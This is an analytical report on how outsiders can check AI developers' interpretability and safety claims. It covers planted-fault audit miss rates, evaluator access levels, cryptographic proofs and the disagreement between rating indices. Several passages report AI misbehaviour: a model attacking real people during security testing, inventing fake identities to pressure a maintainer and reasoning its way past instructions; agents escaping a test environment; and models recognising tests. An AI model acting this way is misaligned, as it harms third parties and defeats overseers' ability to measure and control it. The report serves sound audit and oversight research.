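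Success rates from *AuditBench* give the following:

| Success rate used for s | s | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average across tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

In the last row, the developer can truthfully write that it investigated the model and found no hidden objective, but this should barely change the reader's belief about whether the model has one.

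A method can also pass a small test by luck. If a developer finds all 14 of 14 planted faults, the method's true miss rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below about 5%, the developer would have to find all of 59 independent faults, and four versions of one behaviour shouldn't count as four. A more basic problem is that planting a fault by brief extra training leaves traces that are unusually easy to read, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A fault that emerges over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse, so the measured miss rate is probably too low, though it is still far more informative than having no measurement.

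### Whether interpretability should decide a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for relying on this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, which would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power that a model's behaviour might conceal. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As grounds for optimism, he cited an exercise in which teams searched for a planted fault and some found it using interpretability tools.

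Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current methods leave part of a model's computation unexplained, so failing to find deception is poor evidence that there is none. He doesn't think studying behaviour alone is reliable either, since a capable model could behave well whenever it was being watched. He wants developers to use interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

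So far, the planted-fault tests support Nanda's view. A method that misses 42% of the faults in models built for testing is far from a reliable scan, and the best method in *AuditBench* didn't look inside the model. Amodei was describing a goal, and better tools could still reach it. To show that its tools had done so, a developer would need to publish their miss rates on a varied set of models with planted faults, including some built by others.

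*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a very good scan of a model's internals would not settle whether a hospital or a bank may use the model for a particular purpose, which is what a regulator has to decide. A scan helps to explain how the model works. The paper considers this unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. It draws a comparison with surgeons, who are licensed without any inspection of their brains. It also cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how often hazards could be detected in a model's activations and how often the model acted on them in its output.

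Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for each use instead of a scan: a defined domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A use that fails any one of them should not go ahead. Interpretability findings would count as evidence within this system, alongside behavioural tests and independent review.

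This argument is convincing for loans and medical advice, where mistakes come to light one at a time and an authority can act on them. It is less convincing for the risks that lead developers to publish interpretability findings in system cards, because monitoring and withdrawal don't help much if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The comparison with surgeons also assumes that a test shows how a model ordinarily behaves, but Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can distinguish test transcripts from real ones nearly as well as people can. When a model can recognise a test, its score needs a correction, which an outsider who sees only the answers cannot reliably estimate. The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 tried to estimate that correction. A regulator could reasonably require the developer to run such an experiment while refusing to let it decide a release.

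## Repeating the analysis independently

Even when a developer publishes its controls, baselines and miss rates, readers have to trust that it did the work as described. An auditor can remove some of that doubt by repeating the analysis. She should first rerun it on the developer's own inputs, which checks the code and the arithmetic. Then she should run it on inputs of her own, which checks whether the result holds beyond the cases the developer picked. If she skips the first run and gets a different result on new inputs, she won't know whether the model behaves differently on them or the original analysis contained a mistake.

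### What each step requires

Arguments about access usually start from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The paper argues that an auditor who can only send prompts will miss faults she could find with the model's weights and activations. It also argues that she needs information from outside the model, such as training records and the developer's test results.

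Casper also worked on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that classifies evaluator access. It treats use of the model, information about it, and time separately, because a company can provide plenty of one and little of another. It then defines three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. AL2 adds substantial information and grey-box access, a limited view of the internals such as some activations or the probability of each possible next token. AL3 is white-box access, including the right to retrain the model, with comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the paper proposes these levels as a way to interpret the term.

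They had tests of dangerous capabilities in mind. For checking an interpretability report, the levels match the steps roughly like this:

| Step | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Records a digital fingerprint of the weights, plus the system prompt and safeguards in force | AL1 to receive the fingerprint, AL3 to compute it herself |
| Obtain code and settings | Collects the probe or autoencoder, the layers, thresholds, random seeds and any instructions to an AI judge | AL2 information |
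| Choose new inputs | Writes or draws inputs that the developer has not seen | AL1, and time |
| Rerun | Runs the developer's inputs, then her own | AL2 if the company returns the relevant activations; AL3 for steering, cutting circuits or retraining an autoencoder |
| Compare | Sets her result against the developer's, with a margin she chose beforehand | AL2 information, including the developer's result for each input |
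| Confirm the model in use | Sends some of the same inputs through ordinary customer accounts | AL1, without the developer's knowledge |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, so two parties can check that they hold the same model without comparing billions of numbers. The auditor needs this check because a developer may analyze a different version of the model from the one it releases. For its September card, Anthropic ran its white-box analysis on an early snapshot. An auditor who reproduced that analysis perfectly on the same snapshot would confirm the report but learn little about the released version, so she would have to repeat the analysis on that version too.

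When an auditor runs new inputs on the developer's servers, the developer can study them afterward. An auditor who expects to return should hold some of her inputs back for the next visit.

How closely the results must agree depends on what the auditor reran. If a probe flagged 288 of 800 stored transcripts, her rerun on the same transcripts should flag 288, or perhaps 287 if her machine rounds differently. If it flags 240, something is wrong with the code, the settings or the report. New text from the model and scores from an AI judge both vary from run to run, so she has to allow for chance when the rerun includes either.

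Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from no time before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In less than a week, an auditor could recompute a published percentage but could hardly obtain unfamiliar tools, learn to run them, write new tests and investigate a discrepancy.

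### How far data and computing can replace access

Companies resist giving auditors deep access, so it matters whether an auditor could manage with less. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by simulating auditors with small neural networks trained to do an audit task. The researchers varied how many of the target model's layers each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, then recorded how well it did with every combination.

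Access to a model's internals barely helped auditors estimate the gap between its decisions for two groups. It cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. This is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

In the second task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries she made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seeing the model's raw score improved her result by 0.08 on average, seeing the last hidden layer by 0.06, and seeing the first hidden layer, nearest the input, by another 0.05. The developer in this task handed over real activations from the wrong input. A developer that fabricated activations to fit its answer would be harder to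 catch, though Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers consistently is much harder than changing an answer.

The third task was spotting lies by four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 she scored with no layers and 3,000 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, she scored 0.98. But when the researchers tested auditors on types of lie they hadn't trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and extra access lowered the score on one type of lie.

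If a developer refuses to open the whole model, a regulator could propose that it return only one layer's activations. The developer might agree, and by these estimates an auditor looking for lies would lose little. The estimates are probably somewhat optimistic, since the paper's charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination. The first two tasks also used tiny classifiers.

A more important limit for interpretability reports is that the exchange rate doesn't apply to some claims about a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues ask how well an auditor can answer a question about a model, and she may be free to answer it by another method. But if a developer reports that a certain autoencoder feature was active in 30% of transcripts, she can't check that claim with any number of black-box queries. She needs the autoencoder and the activations from the layer the developer trained it on.

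### Two analyses of one incident

The closest anyone has come to independently repeating a developer's analysis was after an accident at AISI. In July 2026 the institute was testing models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated network to find protected data. It had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused the code.

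Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". The obvious explanation was that it took them for part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic both investigated and published their findings on 23 October.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's investigation. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue with a simulated internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

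After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So a mistaken belief about the maintainer can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task.

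This experiment needed little access to the model and none to its activations. AISI had to edit the text the model received, read its full written reasoning and switch off the filters, all of which Charnock and colleagues would count as black-box access. But the evidence consists of the model's own reasoning and answers, which Järviniemi and colleagues admit they can't verify. They also lacked the information about training that might have explained where the behaviour came from.

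Anthropic had that information and the weights. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists the assessment among the Anthropic interpretability team's recent investigations.

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models behaved much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that they disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were just better at recognising a test. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Opus 5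 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples.

To help settle this, someone could suppress the directions that represent "this is a test" in the newer models, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and rerun the 100 scenarios. This requires AL3 access, so at present Anthropic would have to run the experiment itself or give AISI that access.

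The rates also depend heavily on who built the test. Anthropic had studied a separate group of incidents in September, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. In its simulated version of that case, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 and roughly 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's rate was therefore less than three times that of the newer models, whereas in AISI's scenarios it was at least sixty times theirs. The two tests used different situations and counted different acts, so both results can be correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a badly distorted idea of how much had changed.

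In its September analysis, Anthropic also revised its first account of three incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. After rerunning the model from points within the transcripts and examining its activations, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. The activations added little evidence, since Anthropic says they only "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. Anthropic published the transcript so that others can dispute its reading, but they can't check the activations.

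It found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The first search had missed a whole set of runs with internet access, and preparing for the outside review exposed that gap before the reviewers began work.

Each organisation ran its own experiments for the two October analyses, and AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's as independent. But they shared and discussed findings along the way, and AISI's simulations used a version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic first released, with Claude Opus 5 running the scenarios. AISI also had a reason to prefer finding fault with the model rather than the test, because it had left the internet open and had given some runs faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution. Nothing in either analysis suggests that this affected the results, but it is a good reason for METR to review the incident as a third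 party, as AISI has arranged.

### When the company knows that somebody is measuring

Measurements can change substantially when the people being measured lose control of them, as happened with air-quality monitoring in China. Local governments used to run the monitoring stations, even though the readings reflected on their own officials. From about 2013, the central government replaced these stations with automatic monitors that reported to it directly. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, 2022) used 654 comparisons of readings from just before and after each switch. Reported concentrations of PM10 (fine airborne dust) immediately rose by 35% and stayed at the higher level.

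The air is unlikely to have become a third dirtier on the day a city changed its equipment, so most of the jump probably reflects earlier underreporting. The old figures would then have understated dust levels by about a quarter. The instruments may account for some of the difference, but it is hard to explain by equipment alone why underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

In the United States, many air-quality stations measured only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance, so polluters could know which days were monitored. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data, which cover all six days, and found that particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored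 days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. The average effect is small, but it includes pollution from the many sources that had no reason to respond.

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Regulators would have got the same passing results however many times they repeated the laboratory test.

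An AI developer that knows the date of an audit can do what the American cities did, for example by tightening its safeguards for that week. Unannounced tests through customer accounts would expose this. They would work less well against a model that recognises tests by itself, as the Volkswagen software did, though a model could do this without anyone having designed it to. To detect this, the auditor's inputs have to look like ordinary use.

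The auditor can't inspect a model's activations unannounced, because the developer has to give her access. One possible solution, based on the Chinese monitors, is for the developer to automatically store the activations from a random sample of ordinary traffic, with fingerprints that would reveal any later editing. The auditor could then choose which records to inspect. Customers' privacy would limit how much data anyone could keep.

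Claude Fable 5 shows that a company can distort an outside measurement without intending to cheat. The safeguard that Simula noted lowered the model's performance, and users couldn't see when it was active. An outside evaluator who got a poor answer therefore couldn't tell whether the cause was the safeguard or a lack of ability.

Suppose that a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks, and that a hidden safeguard acts on 30% of them and cuts success on those to 20%. The evaluator measures

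0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

A weaker model with no safeguard could produce the same 48%. The safeguarded model is more dangerous, because someone who removed the safeguard would recover the full 60%. An evaluator comparing Fable 5 with an older model would also have confused a change in the model with a change in the safeguards around it.

Anthropic later reversed its decision to keep the safeguard hidden, but this can't repair results that evaluators had already collected unless Anthropic can identify which of their requests the safeguard affected. An auditor should ask for a marker on every response that shows which version produced it and whether any safeguard changed it. The argument for hiding the safeguard was understandable, since people who can see a safeguard act can learn how to avoid it. A developer who fears that attackers would exploit the marker can give it to auditors only.

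### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons to worry about deep access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get past them, and her notes would be useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff away from other work.

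Other industries have partial solutions to most of these problems. The auditor can send her code to run on the company's machines and receive only the results, so the weights never leave the company. Companies can issue her a temporary account, log every file she opens, show her sensitive documents in a supervised room and have her sign a confidentiality agreement. AISI and Anthropic used a simple version of these controls for the July incident, letting a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones.

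Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks. That seems right for documents and transcripts. It is less certain for weights, which a thief has to copy only once, so auditors should accept working on the company's machines. However, a log that protects the developer's secrets also lets the developer see exactly what the auditor is looking for. A third party could hold the log until the audit is finished.

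Companies have offered METR widely varying access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues write that the researchers could pursue only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, so they could read about what had happened but not rerun it. OpenAI could also redact the report. Anthropic's agreement on its own incidents runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and gives METR transcripts from outside the period in question and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information.

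All this access depends on the company's consent. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release and paused some external cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents. The pause was a reasonable precaution after a test had reached real people, but it also meant that AISI, which had documented the worst behaviour of Mythos 5, could not check Mythos 5.1 before customers got it.

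### What a cryptographic proof can certify

Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without seeing the secrets in it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a string c computed from the weights w that works like a sealed envelope, because the company can't later swap the contents. When a customer with details x receives a decision y and an explanation e, the company attaches a proof that it knows some w for which

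c = commit(w), y = f(w, x), e = E(w, x)

Here f is the model's calculation and E is the agreed explanation method. Anyone can check the proof without learning w.

*ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav, Evan Laufer and colleagues, does this for LIME, a popular explanation method. LIME slightly changes a person's details many times, records how the model's output responds and fits a simple formula to the results. With small neural networks, making a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. A bank could spend that long on each loan refusal, and the proofs would stop it from giving customers explanations that its committed model never produced.

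A language model performs far more arithmetic, and the work needed to produce a proof grows with the amount of arithmetic. Charnock and colleagues say that these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations. They also mention secure enclaves, which are sealed sections of a computer that run agreed code on data neither side can read. An enclave is much faster than a proof, but the auditor has to trust the hardware maker, and current versions need all parties to be online at the same time.

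A valid proof shows only that the company followed the method, which may itself be poor. LIME's simple formula can misrepresent a complicated model, and the proof would still be valid. LIME also chooses its changes to the input at random, so a company that controls the randomness could rerun the method until it got an explanation it liked. The customer can prevent this by supplying part of the randomness after the company has committed to its model.

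No proof can show that the company ran nothing else. The formula above is true if a certain calculation gives a certain result, whether the company ran only that calculation or picked it from fifty. The other forty-nine don't affect the commitment or the proof, and the company could have run them on another copy of the weights. Requiring every analysis to pass through a tamper-proof log would help only if the company had no other computer to use. To find unreported runs, an auditor has to examine the company's computing records and internal messages, and interview staff who are free to answer.

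## Scoring and ranking developers

Reading, testing and replicating an interpretability report takes weeks of expert work, and few customers, investors or legislators will do any of it. A single score for each developer would be much easier for them to use, if it could stand in for the reports. Investors have already tried this with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance. By 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion in combined assets had committed to using ESG information in their decisions, and a growing number relied on ratings to do so.

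### How often ESG raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the scores that six prominent raters gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Some companies that one rater placed in its top tenth scored below average with another.

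It is easier to judge these figures by asking how often two raters would put a random pair of companies in opposite orders. If the scores follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, the probability is

arccos(ρ) / π

| Correlation | Where it occurs | Pairs of companies in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | ESG raters that agree least | 38% |
| 0.54 | Average pair of ESG raters | 32% |
| 0.71 | ESG raters that agree most | 25% |
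| 0.99 | Credit ratings | 5% |

Two raters who assigned scores at random would disagree about half of all pairs, so agreement between ESG raters is, on average, closer to chance than to the agreement between credit raters. Credit raters all estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and they work from financial statements that follow mature standards. ESG raters have no agreed definition of good performance, and companies have had wide discretion over what to report. Anyone who scored AI developers on their interpretability reports would face the same two problems as ESG raters.

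### Why two raters can reverse an order

Suppose two raters score two fictional AI developers, Alder and Birch, on a scale from 0 to 10. For interpretability, Rater 1 counts the analyses each developer has published, while Rater 2 counts the published results that an outsider could recompute. Only Rater 2 considers how well each developer protects whistleblowers.

| Category | Rater 1: Alder | Rater 1: Birch | Rater 2: Alder | Rater 2: Birch |
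|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Outside testing | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Whistleblower protection | – | – | 3 | 6 |

Rater 1 gives its two categories equal weight. Rater 2 gives interpretability 20% and each of the other categories 40%. Changing Rater 1's method into Rater 2's one step at a time shows where the disagreement comes from:

| Calculation | Alder | Birch | Alder's lead |
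|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's rating | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2.0 |
| Use Rater 2's interpretability scores | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Add whistleblower protection, with equal weights | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Use Rater 2's weights, which gives Rater 2's rating | 4.8 | 6.2 | −1.4 |

Alder's lead falls by 3.4 points in total. Differences in how the raters score the same category (measurement) account for 2.0 points, differences in which categories they choose (scope) for 1.0, and differences in weights for 0.4. Both raters could defend their choices, but customers who saw only one rating would choose different developers depending on which one they saw.

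Berg and colleagues did a similar calculation for every pair of ESG raters. They obtained all 709 indicators behind the six ratings, sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety, and estimated how much weight each rater gave each category. Formulas using these weights reproduced 79% to 99% of the variation in the real ratings. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

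Raters disagreed even about facts on the public record. The correlation between their scores was only 0.59 on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people. On lobbying, two raters' scores were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

The exact split depends partly on method. When the researchers used broader categories from a standards body, the share for measurement rose to 60%, as one would expect when more varied indicators share a category. When they used a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. The small role of weights is the most secure result because it held throughout. The study has no true score to compare the ratings with, so it can measure how far raters disagree but can't show which of them, if any, is right.

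Some of the disagreement is systematic, because a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others. After allowing for the company and the category, this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who scores a company in every category lets a general impression influence each score. Another is that some raters won't give a good score to any company that leaves a question unanswered, however well it performs. Because the error isn't random, an investor can't remove all of it by averaging several ratings.

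### Whether more disclosure brings raters together

Chatterji, Durand and colleagues had already found low agreement among six raters in *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (2016). Much of the disagreement remained after they adjusted for the raters' stated differences over what social responsibility means. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that raters measure well and simply value different things. But the researchers had only a small part of the data behind the ratings, so they could not calculate how much of the disagreement came from measurement.

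Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The pattern held when the researchers followed the same companies over time. It also held when they used new disclosure laws as a natural experiment, which makes it harder to explain the pattern by controversial companies choosing to disclose more. Raters disagreed more about outcomes, such as emissions, than about policies.

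Raters can disagree more without their ratings getting worse. If they all give the same low default score to a company that discloses nothing, their scores match even though they know nothing about it. Once the company publishes something, each rater has to interpret it, and their scores spread out. The study shows that disclosure alone doesn't produce agreement, but it can't show whether the ratings became more accurate. Raters of AI developers would probably also disagree more after disclosure, because an interpretability report leaves much more to interpretation than an emissions figure does.

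Rating providers can also change past scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared copies of the provider Refinitiv's historical scores downloaded at different times, and found widespread changes to scores for past years. Companies with higher scores had done better on the stock market in the rewritten data, but the researchers found no such relationship in the original data. The comparison shows that the scores changed but not why, and a provider may have good reasons to apply an improved method to old data. Still, a researcher who used only the rewritten scores could wrongly conclude that the scores available at the time had been a useful guide for investors. Anyone who tracks an AI developer's rating should keep dated copies.

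### Regulating the raters

One proposed remedy is to make raters publish their methods. Readers could then correct for differences in weights and scope, but the raters would still disagree over measurement. In the example of Alder and Birch, a customer who knew both methods could apply the same weights to both ratings and ignore whistleblower protection. On the two remaining categories, Rater 1 would still put Alder two points ahead and Rater 2 would still have a tie. The customer would at least learn that one rater counts publications and the other counts results an outsider could recompute, and could decide which matters more to her.

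A second remedy is to separate rating from a rater's other business. Investors, not the rated companies, have traditionally paid for ESG ratings, so a company can't easily shop around for a favorable rating. This protection weakened when credit-rating companies, which are paid by the companies they rate, bought ESG raters, as Moody's and S&P each did in 2019. Li, Lou and Zhang, in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (2024), found that the acquired raters then gave higher ESG ratings to existing clients of their new owners. The study compared clients with other companies before and after the purchases, so it is fairly good evidence that commercial ties inflate ratings. It doesn't test whether separating the businesses again would correct the ratings, and separation could do little about disagreement between honest raters who measure things differently.

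The European Union has adopted both remedies. Its regulation on ESG ratings has applied since 2 July 2026 and covers raters' organisation, methods and disclosures, according to *ESG Ratings*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the raters directly, as its *ESG Rating Providers* explains. Two sets of detailed rules followed on 28 July, described in the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026). One lists what raters must disclose to the public, to users and to the companies they rate. The other requires safeguards to separate rating from the raters' other activities.

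It is too early to measure whether the regulation has improved ratings. Raters already working in the EU had until 2 November to register for authorisation, according to the law firm Linklaters. A later study could test whether different raters' ratings become more correlated, but they might not even if the regulation succeeds, because it leaves raters free to choose their own measures.

A regulator could go further and impose one method on all raters. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would entrench an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research on better ones. Berg and colleagues (2022) suggested that regulators instead harmonise what companies disclose and require raters to sort their data into common categories. Raters could then keep their own methods, and an investor could replace one rater's water score with another's. The equivalent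 for AI would be requiring raters to publish a separate interpretability score and explain how they measured it.

### What the AI indices count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Most indicators measure whether a company has disclosed a particular fact, such as the computing power used in training, the results of risk evaluations or its policy on whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of this fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers replaced the old indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

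None of the 100 indicators concerns interpretability. The closest assess whether outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards from published code and prompts. The same criteria would be useful for interpretability reports, but a company can meet them without anyone having checked its results. It could publish a badly mistaken conclusion and still meet them, as long as it also published its code and prompts.

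A company's score on the index also depends on how much effort it puts into answering. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers to improve them. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to gather the information themselves. They searched carefully, with help from AI agents, but a company can disclose facts in its own report that no search would find.

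The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, from A+ to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

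Interpretability enters this index mainly as a count of publications. One indicator counts the safety research papers, including those on interpretability, that each company has published since 2023. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba 4 and the other four companies none. The count excludes model cards, so it leaves out the interpretability section of an Anthropic system card. Papers count whether or not their findings hold up. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators in the same domain equally, the paper count would determine about 4% of a company's overall grade.

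Reviewers could choose other weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't calculate how much the experts disagreed, or whether a general impression of a company influenced several of its grades, as the rater effect suggests it might. At least one reviewer doubted interpretability as a main safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention". That reviewer could give a developer little credit for excellent interpretability research.

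Some indicators come closer to measuring accuracy. One measures whether outside experts have verified a developer's safety evaluations, and the reviewers found that almost no company arranges a truly independent review. Others have little to do with accuracy. Two in the domain on information sharing record whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If all ten patterns of behaviour in Anthropic's September card were wrong, neither index could detect the errors.

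### Comparing the two orderings

Eight companies appear in both indices:

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Rank | Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 |
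| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 |

The two indices rank 5 of the 28 possible pairs of companies in opposite orders, and their scores correlate at 0.84. This is higher than for any pair of ESG raters, but with only eight companies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97, so the true agreement could be no better than that between ESG raters. The indices also cover different periods and different models. DeepSeek's position differs most between the two. It releases its models' weights, which helps with transparency, but it has published no safety framework.

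The agreement is weak evidence that either index is right, because both rely mainly on what companies publish. A developer that publishes a great deal will tend to score well on both, even if much of it is inaccurate. A transparency index is right to give no credit when a company discloses nothing, but a safety index that does the same is guessing about the company's undisclosed practices. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety practice.

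Rankings also depend on which companies are included. IBM has the best score in the Transparency Index but doesn't appear in the Safety Index, which is limited mainly to developers of the most capable models. Letter grades can make small differences in score look larger to customers who see only the letters. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's report gives its grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

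### What an index can do well

An index can quickly show which reports are missing something, though it can't replace reading each one. Its makers need neither access to a model's weights nor the developer's permission. Wan and colleagues spent a year on theirs, a lot of work for a small team but much less than auditing 13 companies would take. They compared which topics companies across the industry cover in their reports, and found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports.

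Companies have sometimes responded to the index by disclosing more. For the 2024 edition, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But this was also the first year the researchers asked companies to submit reports, so the increase is better evidence for the effect of direct requests than for the effect of rankings. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports then fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project page for the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

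Public indices may also have less information to score in future. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct companies to disclose information privately. If a developer gave its interpretability results only to a regulator, a public index could record that the regulator had received them but could not score their contents.

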